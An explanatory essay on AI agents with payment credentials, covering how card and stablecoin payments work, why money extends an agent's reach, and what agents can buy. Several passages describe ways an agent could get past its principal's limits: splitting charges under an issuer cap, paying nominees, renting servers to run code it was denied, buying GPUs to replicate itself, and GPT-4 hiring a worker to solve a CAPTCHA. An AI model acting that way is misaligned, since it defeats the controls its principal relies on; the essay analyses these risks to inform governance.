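# Money as a General-Purpose Tool for AI Agents, and How Far Spending Controls Limit It

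## How an AI agent comes to hold a means of payment

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Its tools may include a web browser, an email account, a programming environment and, since about 2025, a way to pay. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and usually the one whose money it spends. Giving an agent the ability to spend raises the questions of how much it can then do in the world and how far spending caps, seller restrictions and approval steps limit this.

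*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of an agent that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges the refill. The note describes a shift from "click-to-pay", where a person picks the item and presses the button, to "decide-to-pay", where the person sets an objective and some limits, and software picks the seller, the price and the moment.

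An affordance is a possibility for action that a tool or an environment offers an agent. For example, a browser lets an agent read pages and fill in forms, and a card number lets it buy from sellers who take cards online. Reach is the set of outcomes an agent can bring about with the access it has, regardless of its goals. An agent that works faithfully for its principal and an agent that a stranger has hijacked through text planted on a web page (a prompt injection) have the same reach if they run on the same model and hold the same card. A principal can therefore estimate an agent's reach without first determining its goals.

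### Capability and power

A related distinction, between capability and power, is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that to understand how AI will affect the world, we should examine its power rather than its intelligence. In podcast remarks reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said power belongs to the system and its surroundings together, and "that environment is something that we control".

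A payment credential, meaning anything that lets its holder start a payment, changes what an AI agent can get done without changing the model's capability. Suppose the same model runs the propane task twice, once with a card number and once without. It is equally capable both times, but only the run with the card number ends in a delivery. The other run gives the household a well-researched paragraph about propane prices.

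In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to reject the first step in the argument that more capable systems more or less inevitably become more powerful, so safety work should concentrate on keeping control of them afterwards. As dkalish explains their position in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, institutions, incentives and rules determine how people deploy a system and under what constraints, and that is largely where safety lies. A few months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and added that many limits on AI's power are external to the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. A bank's decision to decline a charge looks like a limit of this kind.

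In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction. He writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most people would instead say that Stalin had power, much of which came from his office and an apparatus that obeyed him.

The main criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the focus on power obscures the simple fact that a large enough gap in intelligence will decide outcomes, even if small gaps are hard to measure. The paper accepts that auditing, monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI stays near human level, but doubts that they hold against something much more capable. It also argues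 that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, set the pace at which AI spreads.

Both objections apply to payments. If ten banks refuse to give agents a card but one wallet provider doesn't ask whether a customer is an agent, the banks' refusals limit very little. Capable agents may also find ways around an external limit. An issuer that declines every charge above $200 will decline a $300 charge from any agent, but a more capable agent is more likely to think of splitting it into two charges of $150, or of persuading a person to pay. An agent's power therefore depends on its capability as well as its access, and capability probably accounts for a growing share of it as models improve. Access still deserves separate study because a principal can list the credentials an agent holds and revoke one in a minute, but cannot easily tell how capable the agent is or what it will try.

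### One purchase by card

Suppose the propane agent orders a refill for $180 and pays by card. The order then passes through several firms.

1. The agent fills in the supplier's checkout page with the card number, expiry date and security code, or submits a token, a stand-in number that the card network can match to the real card. The supplier is the merchant.
2. The merchant's website sends the card details and the amount to its processor, the firm that handles card payments for it, usually in partnership with the bank that receives the merchant's money.
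3. The processor forwards an authorisation request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network works out from the card number which firm provided the card and routes the request there.
4. That firm, the issuer, decides. It checks that the card is active, that the balance or credit line covers $180, that the charge breaks no limit on the card and that it does not resemble fraud. The request normally contains the amount, the merchant's name and a code for the merchant's line of business. It does not normally list what is in the basket.
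5. The approval or refusal returns along the same route, typically within seconds. If the issuer approves, it sets $180 of the balance or credit line aside. The merchant has a promise at this point and no money.
6. Settlement comes later. The merchant submits the approved charge, the network totals what the banks owe one another, and the issuer pays the merchant's bank, less fees, usually within a few business days. A credit cardholder repays the issuer later still, when the bill arrives.

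At step 4, a firm with its own or its customer's money at stake can refuse a card payment. The cardholder can also dispute the charge for some time afterwards, and the issuer may reverse it.

At step 4, the issuer examines the credential and the pattern of spending. An ordinary request contains no field that reliably shows whether a person or a program entered the card number. Visa and Mastercard are trying to add one. Davidovic and Tourpe describe "Know Your Agent" schemes in which the networks register agents and use cryptographic signatures to tell them from malicious bots.

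Davidovic and Tourpe divide any payment by an agent into three layers, which fit the propane order well enough. First, the agent turns an objective into a specific order. Fixed rules then determine whether that order may proceed, and finally settlement systems execute it without reinterpreting it. They separate the layers because language models produce text by sampling from probabilities, so the same instruction can lead to different orders, while a payment system has to give the same answer to the same request every time. They would confine the variability to the first layer. They offer this as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows it.

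The principle is sound, but the second layer can act only on the information it receives. If the agent orders $180 of propane for the wrong address, the purchase still passes every check at step 4.

### A transfer from a stablecoin wallet

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the same value as a currency, usually the US dollar. Holders store and transfer it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A basic wallet consists of a public address, which works like an account number, and a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who has it spend whatever the address holds.

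To pay the propane supplier this way, the agent's software writes a message naming the token, the amount and the supplier's address, signs it with the key, and broadcasts it. The computers that run the ledger check that the signature matches the agent's address and that this address holds enough tokens to cover the transfer and any fee, then record the transfer. Approval and settlement are practically a single step, which often takes seconds.

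No firm in that sequence does the issuer's job. The computers check whether the signature is valid, and a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the principal, the agent or a thief. There is also no dispute procedure like the card networks'. The principal gets the money back if the supplier chooses to return it or a court orders it to.

That description fits a plain wallet, with two qualifications. The companies behind the large stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, but they tend to do so after a theft or at the request of the authorities, not as a check on each payment. A principal can also keep the tokens in a programmable wallet. Davidovic and Tourpe list standards for such wallets that enforce spending limits, restrictions on who may receive money, and approval steps. With those in place, the key alone is no longer enough to spend the tokens. Unlike a card,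 which comes with somebody who can refuse a payment, a wallet has such a check only if someone builds it.

Much of the interest in giving agents wallets comes from lower transaction costs. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, fixed fees made card payments of less than a dollar uneconomic, while newer blockchains settle a transfer for fractions of a cent, which makes payments between one cent and one dollar practical. This helps an agent that buys single database lookups from different sellers within seconds far more than it helps a household buying propane.

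### Four arrangements

Products for agent payments differ more in branding than in structure. Nearly all use one of these four arrangements or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Who can refuse a single payment | Whose money it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent proposes and a human pays | No credential | The principal, then the issuer | The principal's, or a loan to the principal |
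| The agent uses the principal's card | The principal's card number, or a token for it | The issuer | The principal's, or a loan to the principal |
| The agent has its own limited credential | A separate card number or token with limits attached | The issuer, which also applies those limits | The principal's, or a loan to the principal |
| The agent controls a wallet key | The private key | Nobody, in a plain wallet | The principal's tokens |

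The AI agent never appears in the last column because software is not a legal person and cannot own anything. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment regimes also require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognised agent. "Agent" here has its older legal sense of a person or firm with authority to act for someone else, and a program does not gain that status by being called an agent.

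Meta's shopping agent, Muse, belongs in the first row. It searches for products and works through the checkout, then presents the purchase for the user's final approval, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). The agent influences the purchase by choosing what the user sees, but no money leaves the user's account until the user approves.

When an agent uses the principal's own card, the kind of card determines whose money it spends. A debit card draws on the principal's bank balance, which is a debt the bank owes the principal. A credit card draws on the issuer's money, which the principal must then repay. With either card, the agent's purchases appear on the same statement as the principal's own and count toward the same limit. Some payment firms, including Stripe, let an agent start a payment with a method the principal has approved in advance, without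 exposing the card number to the agent.

Mastercard launched a product of the third kind on 17 September 2026. A cardholder gives the agent a virtual card, a card number created in software, and can limit the amount, restrict the retailers or require approval before checkout. Requiring approval brings the arrangement close to the first row again. The card is the agent's own only in the sense that nobody else uses the number. Purchases draw on the principal's account or credit line, or on a prepaid balance that the issuer owes the principal. This makes ownership fairly clear but leaves open who is responsible for mistakes. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would bear the loss if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to its digital record of those instructions and did not name a party.

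The difference between control and ownership is clearest with a wallet key. If the principal funded the wallet, the principal ordinarily owns the tokens, and an agent or thief with the key controls them without owning them. The ledger records addresses but not legal ownership, so a principal whose tokens have gone astray has to prove ownership elsewhere, probably in court, against a recipient who may be hard to find. Where a company keeps the key for its customers, their rights depend largely on their contract with the company. Even when the rightful owner controls a token, it is usually a claim on the firm that issued it, worth a dollar as long as that firm can pay.

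### How common agent payments are

In late 2026 the infrastructure for agent payments is well ahead of its use. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a payments consultancy, reviewed 80 of the largest companies in the United States and the European Union in August and found 4 that support checkout by an AI agent, all American. No consumer brand had joined since its previous count in December and January. The firm attributes this partly to Walmart's withdrawal in March from checkout inside ChatGPT, where shoppers completed purchases at a third of the rate on Walmart's own site. Agent payments are also rare in business software. Among 20 large finance and accounting tools, almost all offered their own agents or connections for other firms' agents, but almost none let an agent move money.

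Shoppers are reluctant too. Sataua reported in September that 7% of fashion shoppers surveyed in the United States and Britain said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned that survey, and vendors' polls on this subject need to be read with some care. In one for Visa (2026), 23% of US consumers said they trust generative AI to handle payments, rising to 61% if Visa secures the transaction.

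Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much agents spend. Seven weeks earlier, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, had said that consumers were using AI to shop but were not yet handing agents control of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

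These figures mostly cover consumer card purchases made through official channels. They leave out purchases where a developer pastes a card number into an agent's instructions and sends it to an ordinary checkout page, as well as small stablecoin payments between programs. Nobody seems to have a good count of either. The first method is harder than it sounds, because online shops have spent years building defences against bots on the assumption, as Flagship Advisory Partners put it, that all bots are bad.

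## The argument that a payment account gives general reach

Few agents spend money on their own yet, so the argument that a payment credential is an unusually powerful tool rests mostly on reasoning about what agents could do with one. Peter Denton gives a short version of the argument in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. Denton starts from "unhobbling", the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for changes that make a finished model much more capable without much extra computing power. Examples include better prompts, longer inputs, and tools such as a web browser or somewhere to run code.

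Denton counts financial access as another such tool, and perhaps a crucial one. An agent that can pay can trade with people and with other AI systems, so it can get some tasks done more cheaply and complete others that it otherwise could not. It could hire people, buy computing power to replicate itself, or advertise on social media to influence how people see AI.

Denton describes this as a gain in capability. If capability and power are different things, most of it is a gain in power. The one purchase by an agent that Denton cites in support dates from 2023, when OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The model was no better at CAPTCHAs afterwards. It got past one because someone else solved it. A single episode in a pre-release test is also thin evidence of how reliably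 agents turn money into results, so the general claim has to stand on argument. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Money exchanges for most inputs to action.
2. Enough sellers will deal with an agent, or with a nominee, meaning someone who buys on its behalf.
3. Inputs that an agent buys can replace abilities or permissions that its principal did not give it.
4. So permission to pay is permission for an open-ended set of actions.

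### What money exchanges for

An input here is anything a plan uses up or relies on, such as computing time, a delivery, a translation or an hour of someone's attention. The claim that money can buy most inputs is open to objection because some of the most important ones are not for sale, such as a twenty-year reputation, a seat on a court or the loyalty of an army. "Most" is also hard to define, because there is no agreed way to count inputs.

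I would drop the word "most". The conclusion follows as long as the list of purchasable inputs is long and varied enough that their combinations go well beyond what the principal had in mind, which is easy to grant in a market economy. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observes in *Freedom and Money*, a 2001 article about poverty, that most things in our society cost money and that offering money is the only way to avoid being stopped when we try to take them.

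Economists have a standard way to write down what a sum of money can buy. Suppose *n* goods are on sale. A bundle **x** lists a quantity of each good, and **p** lists their prices. The cost of the bundle, written **p**·**x**, is each price times each quantity, added up. With *m* dollars to spend, the buyer's budget set is every bundle that costs no more than *m*:

B(**p**, *m*) = { **x** ≥ 0 : **p**·**x** ≤ *m* }

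An agent with $200 could buy 100 hours of computing time at $2 an hour, 10 hours of freelance work at $20 an hour, or a mix, such as 50 hours of computing time and 5 hours of freelance work. On a graph with one good on each axis, the combinations it can afford fill a triangle.

The budget set gives "universal" an exact meaning. For any good priced at *m* or less, the set contains a bundle that includes it, and the inequality has no term for the purpose of the purchase. Anything without a price is outside the set, however large *m* is.

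More money and more sellers enlarge the set in different ways. If *m* doubles to $400, the agent can buy 200 hours of computing or 20 hours of work. The triangle grows but keeps its shape, so the agent can buy more of both goods, but only in proportions that were already available. Suppose instead that *m* stays at $200 and a website starts selling the agent advertising at $5 per thousand views. The agent can still buy at most 100 hours of computing or 10 hours of work, but the graph gains a third axis and the triangle becomes a pyramid. The agent can now combine advertising with computing and work, which no amount of money allowed before. A seller's refusal to deal with agents has the same effect as an infinite price.

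The number of different bundles a buyer can afford grows quickly as sellers offer new goods. If every good comes in $1 units, a buyer with *k* whole dollars and *n* goods to choose from can afford (*k* + *n*)! / (*k*! *n*!) bundles, including the empty one. With $10 and two goods, that is 66. Doubling the money raises the number to 231, while adding a third good instead raises it to 286. With $10 and ten goods, it is 184,756.

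The contrast is somewhat less sharp for real goods. If a data-centre contract has a $5,000 minimum, an agent with $200 cannot buy part of it, so raising *m* far enough does add a new kind of good to what the agent can buy. A second seller of a good already on the list adds no axis, although it may lower the price. Still, a spending cap limits *m* and a restriction on sellers limits the list of goods, so a principal who sets only one leaves the other unchanged.

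An agent's reach also depends on what it can do with the bundle it acquires and the tools it already has. Two agents with identical budget sets can therefore differ greatly in reach, because one can do more with 50 hours of computing.

### Sellers who refuse

The premise about willing sellers looks weak in late 2026, because so few large companies support checkout by an AI agent. Cohen's article raises a more general version of this worry. Besides money, a buyer must have information and a willing seller and, for many purchases, be old enough to make a contract. Cohen therefore calls money an "inus condition" of access, the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Money is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together get a person the good, but it isn't enough without the others, and the person could also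 get the good in another way, such as by receiving it as a gift.

Cohen can set aside the conditions other than money because the article compares rich people with poor people, and those conditions apply to both. We can't do the same when comparing a person and an AI agent with the same card, because they have equal money but face different conditions. A shop that would sell to any adult may turn away software, and software cannot make a contract in its own name. Cohen also reports a remark by the philosopher Hillel Steiner that money would lose some of its status as a general medium of exchange if sellers were too ready to withhold goods from selected customers. Agents that shop through official channels are roughly in the position of those customers.

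The reply depends on nominees, who buy on the agent's behalf. Suppose 79 shops out of 80 refuse the agent, but one freelancer will place orders anywhere for a 10% fee. The agent can then buy anything from the 79 shops at 1.1 times the listed price, within its budget. On this view, one seller can be "enough sellers" if it sells the service of buying from others. The principal can also be the nominee, if the agent recommends a purchase and the principal clicks to buy it.

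Using a nominee does not eliminate refusals, because a freelancer can ask what the order is for, keep the money, deliver the wrong thing or call the police. It replaces a certain refusal with a higher price, a delay and some chance of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that some philosophers measure political freedom by considering how many combinations of actions other people would prevent and how probable that prevention is. An agent's reach should be measured the same way, with each combination discounted by the probability that someone involved will refuse.

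With that correction, I think the premise holds for ordinary goods and services, which many people will buy for a stranger at a small markup. It is much weaker where the law requires sellers to find out who the customer really is.

### Buying around a missing ability or permission

According to the third premise, an agent can use money to make up for an ability it lacks. For example, an agent that cannot photograph a gas gauge can pay someone to do it. One objection is that making the purchase also requires abilities. The agent has to know that it needs a photograph, find someone suitable, describe the job and tell whether the picture shows the right gauge. On this objection, money complements an agent's capability but cannot replace it, and a weak agent will mostly waste a large budget.

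That is true of many purchases, but the premise still holds wherever checking a result is easier than producing it. The CAPTCHA is an extreme case because the website checks the answer, and the buyer only has to see whether the next page loads. Legal advice is at the other extreme, because a client who could tell good advice from bad would hardly need the lawyer. Money therefore replaces some abilities well and others badly. Similarly, Cohen says that the defining function of a knife is to cut, which does not mean that any knife can cut any block of stone.

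Permissions work differently, and I find the premise more worrying for them. Suppose a principal gives the propane agent a browser and a card but, as a precaution, nowhere to run code. The agent can rent a server for a few dollars and run code there. The principal's restriction covered only the principal's own machine, and the server company has no reason to know about it. Legal requirements for permission are harder to get around. The agent cannot buy a licence to prescribe medicine, but it can pay for an appointment with a doctor, who then decides, under their own licence, whether to prescribe anything.

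The server example also shows how money compares with the two tools that Denton puts beside it.

| Tool | What it is general over | What runs out | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution | Any computation that fits the machine | Memory and running time | Whoever controls the machine |
| Web access | Whatever websites offer their visitors | Little, apart from time and usage limits | Each website |
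| Money | Whatever someone will sell to the agent or its nominee | The budget | Each seller and, with a card, the issuer |

Code execution is universal in the strictest sense that a general programming language can express any computation, given enough memory and time. But its output is data, which can't get propane delivered unless it reaches someone who acts on it. With web access, an agent can send data to other people's systems and get a great deal done there for free. Money adds the goods and services that people provide only when paid, including nearly all physical work.

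Money is less general in one respect, because a script can be run again but $180 spent on propane is gone. An agent also cannot use a card number without a browser or some other connection to a seller. Money is distinctive because it can buy more of the other two tools, as when the agent in the example used a browser and a few dollars to get code execution. An agent that can write code and use the web may also be able to earn money by selling its work.

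Denton goes further and writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. That seems too strong to me. A malicious program can spread to many computers without anyone buying anything, and a free social media account can reach a large audience. An agent with no money can still use whatever others give away and whatever it can earn, borrow or steal, which is enough for some purposes.

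### Is it permission, or only possibility?

The conclusion depends on inferring permission to act from permission to pay. Political philosophers have debated a very similar inference about poor people.

Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, defined "negative" freedom as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Inability alone does not count as unfreedom, so a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not oppressed. A man may also be too poor to buy a loaf of bread, travel round the world or go to court, even though no law forbids him. Berlin held that such a man may think of himself as unfree only if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him short of money. In a later passage, which Cohen quotes, Berlin separated liberty from "the conditions of its exercise". On this view, a man who is too poor to use his legal rights still has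 them, even though they are worth nothing to him.

Cohen, who had been Berlin's student, accepts for the sake of argument that only interference by other people takes away freedom. But he thinks it is a mistake to class a lack of money with lameness or ignorance. An able-bodied woman who cannot afford the train to visit her sister in Glasgow can still walk onto the platform and sit down in a carriage, but the conductor will put her off. The whole point of money, Cohen argues, is to remove that interference. A person without money therefore faces interference that a person with money does not, and is less free in Berlin's own sense.

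Cohen imagines a society without money in which the state owns everything and issues tickets. Each ticket lists several packages of actions, and its holder may carry out any one of them. For example, a ticket might let its holder either plough a field and go to the opera, or cross the field and take a trip to Glasgow. Armed force stops anyone who tries to do something that is not on their tickets. Cohen argues that a sum of money is in effect a very general ticket, "a license to perform a disjunction of conjunctions of actions".

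The budget set has this form. Each affordable bundle is a conjunction (50 hours of computing *and* 5 hours of work), and the set as a whole is a disjunction, because the buyer can choose one bundle *or* another. An agent with $200 can therefore do any one of a vast number of things, but only a few of them together.

Cohen calls money "tantamount to" a licence rather than a licence itself, because a shop may refuse to sell its goods or may give them away. These exceptions make little practical difference to human customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls purchasing power a very reliable indicator, in a normal market economy, of how much other people will interfere with you.

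Chris Freiman, another critic of Cohen, objects in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a draft paper defending capitalism, that every system of property involves interference. Workers who own a railway together will also stop people from riding without permission. If shops stopped selling sweaters for money, a queue or a lottery would decide who got one, and somebody would have to enforce the result. Agents already encounter tickets other than money, such as passwords and invitations. Each opens one particular service, and it is fairly clear in advance which one, whereas a payment card does not indicate which services it will open.

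A defender of Berlin would presumably answer that a card gives the propane agent no new liberty, because no rule barred the agent from getting a tank of propane beforehand and the card merely supplied the means. Whether the same reasoning holds for poor people is still disputed. The dispute doesn't affect an agent's reach, which covers everything the agent can bring about, whether money removed an obstacle or provided a means.

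However, "permission" is a misleading word for what money gives its holder. Cohen discusses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's proposal to use "liberty" for what is permissible and "freedom" for what is actually possible. The woman bound for Glasgow has the liberty to go but lacks the freedom. Cohen also mentions the reverse case, a traveller with an undetectable forged passport, who is free to enter a country without being at liberty to. An AI agent with a card is often in the traveller's position. Its principal authorised one propane order, but the card would pay for many other things. The principal has not permitted them all, and a court might care a good deal about the difference. A working payment credential therefore makes an open-ended set of actions possible, whichever of them the principal meant to allow.

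With a finite budget, a finite number of sellers and goods that come in whole units, the budget set is finite, but it is "open-ended" in the sense that nobody can write it out. Cohen remarks that only our limited knowledge and mental capacity keep us from seeing which freedoms a five-pound note confers. A principal has the same limits, and sellers add products and change prices every day. If an agent's only tool reads a thermometer, its principal can work out in advance everything the agent could do with it and decide whether to accept that. But nobody can review a card's uses one by one, so the principal has to approve them as a class, by amount, by seller or by date.

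### Reach without a motive

A separate, better-known argument also connects AI with acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, holds that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. In his *AGI-08 Talk* on the paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. He argues that more space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently powerful system will try to get them, even if it was built only to play chess, and will have no built-in concern for the people it hurts. A later text on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists the ways to take resources from others as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder"; paying for things falls under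 trade, the first and mildest of these.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to get them.

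People tend to forget the limits Bostrom puts on his thesis that certain agents will seek resources. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather them efficiently or turn them into something useful. Competition from agents of similar power is a further complication. The thesis also doesn't predict which steps agents will take to get resources.

The thesis is contested. In a draft paper, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test it, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow concluded that we should think such an agent's choices no more likely than not to help it acquire resources. Critics have answered that the thesis is about agents positioning themselves for later decisions, which they think Gallow's models fail to capture.

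The argument about reach doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, or on whether advanced AI systems tend to accumulate wealth. A loyal agent and a hijacked one have the same reach, and even a loyal agent that buys propane with a $200 card can misread the tank level and order fuel that nobody needs.

If anything, an agent's reason to want money depends on the premises about inputs and sellers. Bostrom notes that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them. An agent with an arbitrary goal would have a reason to want money only if money could buy things that advance that goal, which is roughly what those premises assert. Where sellers refuse agents and nominees are scarce, money is worth less to an agent, and the agent has less reason to accumulate it.

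## What an agent can buy: computing power, services, advertising and human work

Denton gave computing power, advertising and hired people as examples of what an agent might buy. Online services, such as paid data and software, also belong on the list. In late 2026, all four are sold in amounts small enough to put on a household card. Sellers differ more in the information they ask for about the buyer than in price.

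### Computing power

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. An agent can use a rented machine to run code outside its principal's control. Runpod, one of these companies, charges $4.39 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, according to its price list, *GPU Cloud Pricing*. The newer B200 costs $7.99 an hour and the cheapest card $0.27. Runpod bills by the second, requires no commitment and starts clusters of up to 64 GPUs within minutes. Customers who want a larger, reserved cluster have to contact the sales team, so a person looks at the order.

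Other providers charge quite different prices for the same chip. In mid-October, the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An agent paying the index price would get about 60% more hours for its money than one paying Runpod's listed price.

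Agents, like people, sometimes can't rent computing power because none is available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of GPU. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

Denton's most alarming example was an agent that buys computing power to replicate itself. Prices limit how long a copy could run. The largest models with downloadable weights need several data-centre GPUs at once. If a copy needed eight H100s, it would cost $35.12 an hour at Runpod's listed price, or about $843 a day, so $1,000 would keep it running for a little over 28 hours. After that, it would need an income or another donor. Even with enough money, an agent that runs on a closed model normally has no access to the weights it would have to copy.

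An agent can, however, pay for more use of a closed model, including one better than its own. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the price of both models as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, notes that input the model has recently processed costs $0.20 per million tokens. This discount matters for agents because they send much of the same text back to the model at every step.

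Being able to buy access to other models complicates the distinction between capability and power, because a weak agent that pays Fable 5.2 to plan its next step becomes part of a more capable system. If the agent hands over the whole task, it doesn't need to judge the plan. The objection that a weak agent would waste most of a large budget is therefore weaker when a strong model will do the work.

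The two Anthropic products are the same model at the same price, but money alone is not enough to buy both. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and according to Vonk only customers who pass through a verification programme can get it.

### Online services and data

Many online services offer an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or work from another, often for a price per request. Runpod, for example, lists AI-generated images at 14 cents or less each and four-second video clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 at 40 cents. An agent can also buy data that isn't available on free web pages, and finished software that it would otherwise have to write.

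Some services, such as domain registration, give an agent a lasting presence. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), a web registrar's description of its own product, describes an assistant buying a domain name for $10.39 a year, plus a $0.20 fee and card processing. The assistant finds an available name, asks the user to confirm, and completes the purchase about three seconds after the user agrees. If the user's prepaid balance is too low, the assistant first tops it up from the user's card.

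Agents can also buy business software. At the end of November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, began letting them buy selected software, APIs and data on its marketplace (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*). The charges go on the customer's existing AWS bill, which raises questions about credit, and the customer's usual budgets and controls apply. AWS also introduced a checkout for American customers without an AWS account, which requires a credit card and either an email address or a social login. Companies that want to sell to agents must register and pass a review, so AWS checks sellers more closely than it checks buyers without an account.

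Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wants to remove the sign-up as well. Under its scheme, an agent requests a page or service, Cloudflare quotes a price, the agent pays in a stablecoin, and Cloudflare grants access once the payment clears. Nobody has to enter card details or subscribe. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the tool was in a closed test for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, with wide release planned by early 2027.

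Other sites refuse agents that can pay. In October, Amazon and JPMorgan were both blocking agents able to pay in stablecoins, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). Yet Amazon also sells to agents through its AWS marketplace. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent on the marketplace is tied to a customer AWS already bills, whereas a website often cannot tell whom a visiting agent works for.

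### Advertising

An agent can buy an audience through advertising. It can publish a page for almost nothing, but perhaps nobody will read it. An advertising platform will show the page to strangers chosen by place, age or interest. Some of them may then buy, sign, donate or go somewhere, so the agent can also influence how other people use their own money and time.

The large platforms have no list price. The advertiser sets a budget and a target audience, and the platform automatically auctions each ad space as it becomes available. Depending on the campaign, the winner pays per click or per thousand views. Prices vary several-fold by country, audience and season, so the $5 per thousand views used earlier is only a convenient round number.

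Advertising platforms tend to require more information about buyers than GPU rental companies do. Google's advertiser verification programme requires documents proving the legal identity of the person or organisation behind an account, and Google publishes the verified name with the ads. It may request the documents before or after the first ad runs. Google and Meta also review each ad against their content rules, usually within a day. Where the platforms accept political ads, they require further checks.

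These checks establish who is answerable for an account, but little about who operates it. An agent connected to a verified company's advertising account can start a new campaign without another identity check. An agent without that access has to find a person or company willing to let it use an account in their name.

An agent has less need for an account if it hires people instead. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported in *Hire a human* that in October the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The sign probably reached fewer people than $70 of online advertising would have, but no advertising platform had to approve it.

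### Human work

A hired person can go to a place, handle objects, sign for a parcel and talk to people who would ignore an email. On ordinary gig platforms such as TaskRabbit and Upwork, the customer is supposed to be a person or a business. Weiler used RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. An agent can search the workers' profiles by skill, location and price through a software connection, then post a task with a fee. People apply, and the platform holds the fee in escrow until the work is done.

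Prices for human work are low. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found a median fee of $25 per worker. Apart from two joke listings at about a million dollars, fees ran from $1 to $1,000. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto whose listing gave no reason for the task. It paid someone €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video.

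It is harder to tell how many of the customers are agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 listings (32.7%) came through the software connections rather than the website. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 genuine tasks in a later snapshot, from 31 May. Of these, 72 (9%) had a label naming an agent or bot as the customer, and they came from only 20 display names.

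The two studies counted different things, so the gap between 33% and 9% does not show that agents' use of the site declined. People with some technical skill can also post through a software connection, and an automated browser can post through the website, so the connection is an imperfect sign of who is posting. The labels are even less reliable, since 300 of the 303 listings in February were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through software. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé in October that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) similarly describes the typical hiring agent as working for a company or developer who connected it to the site.

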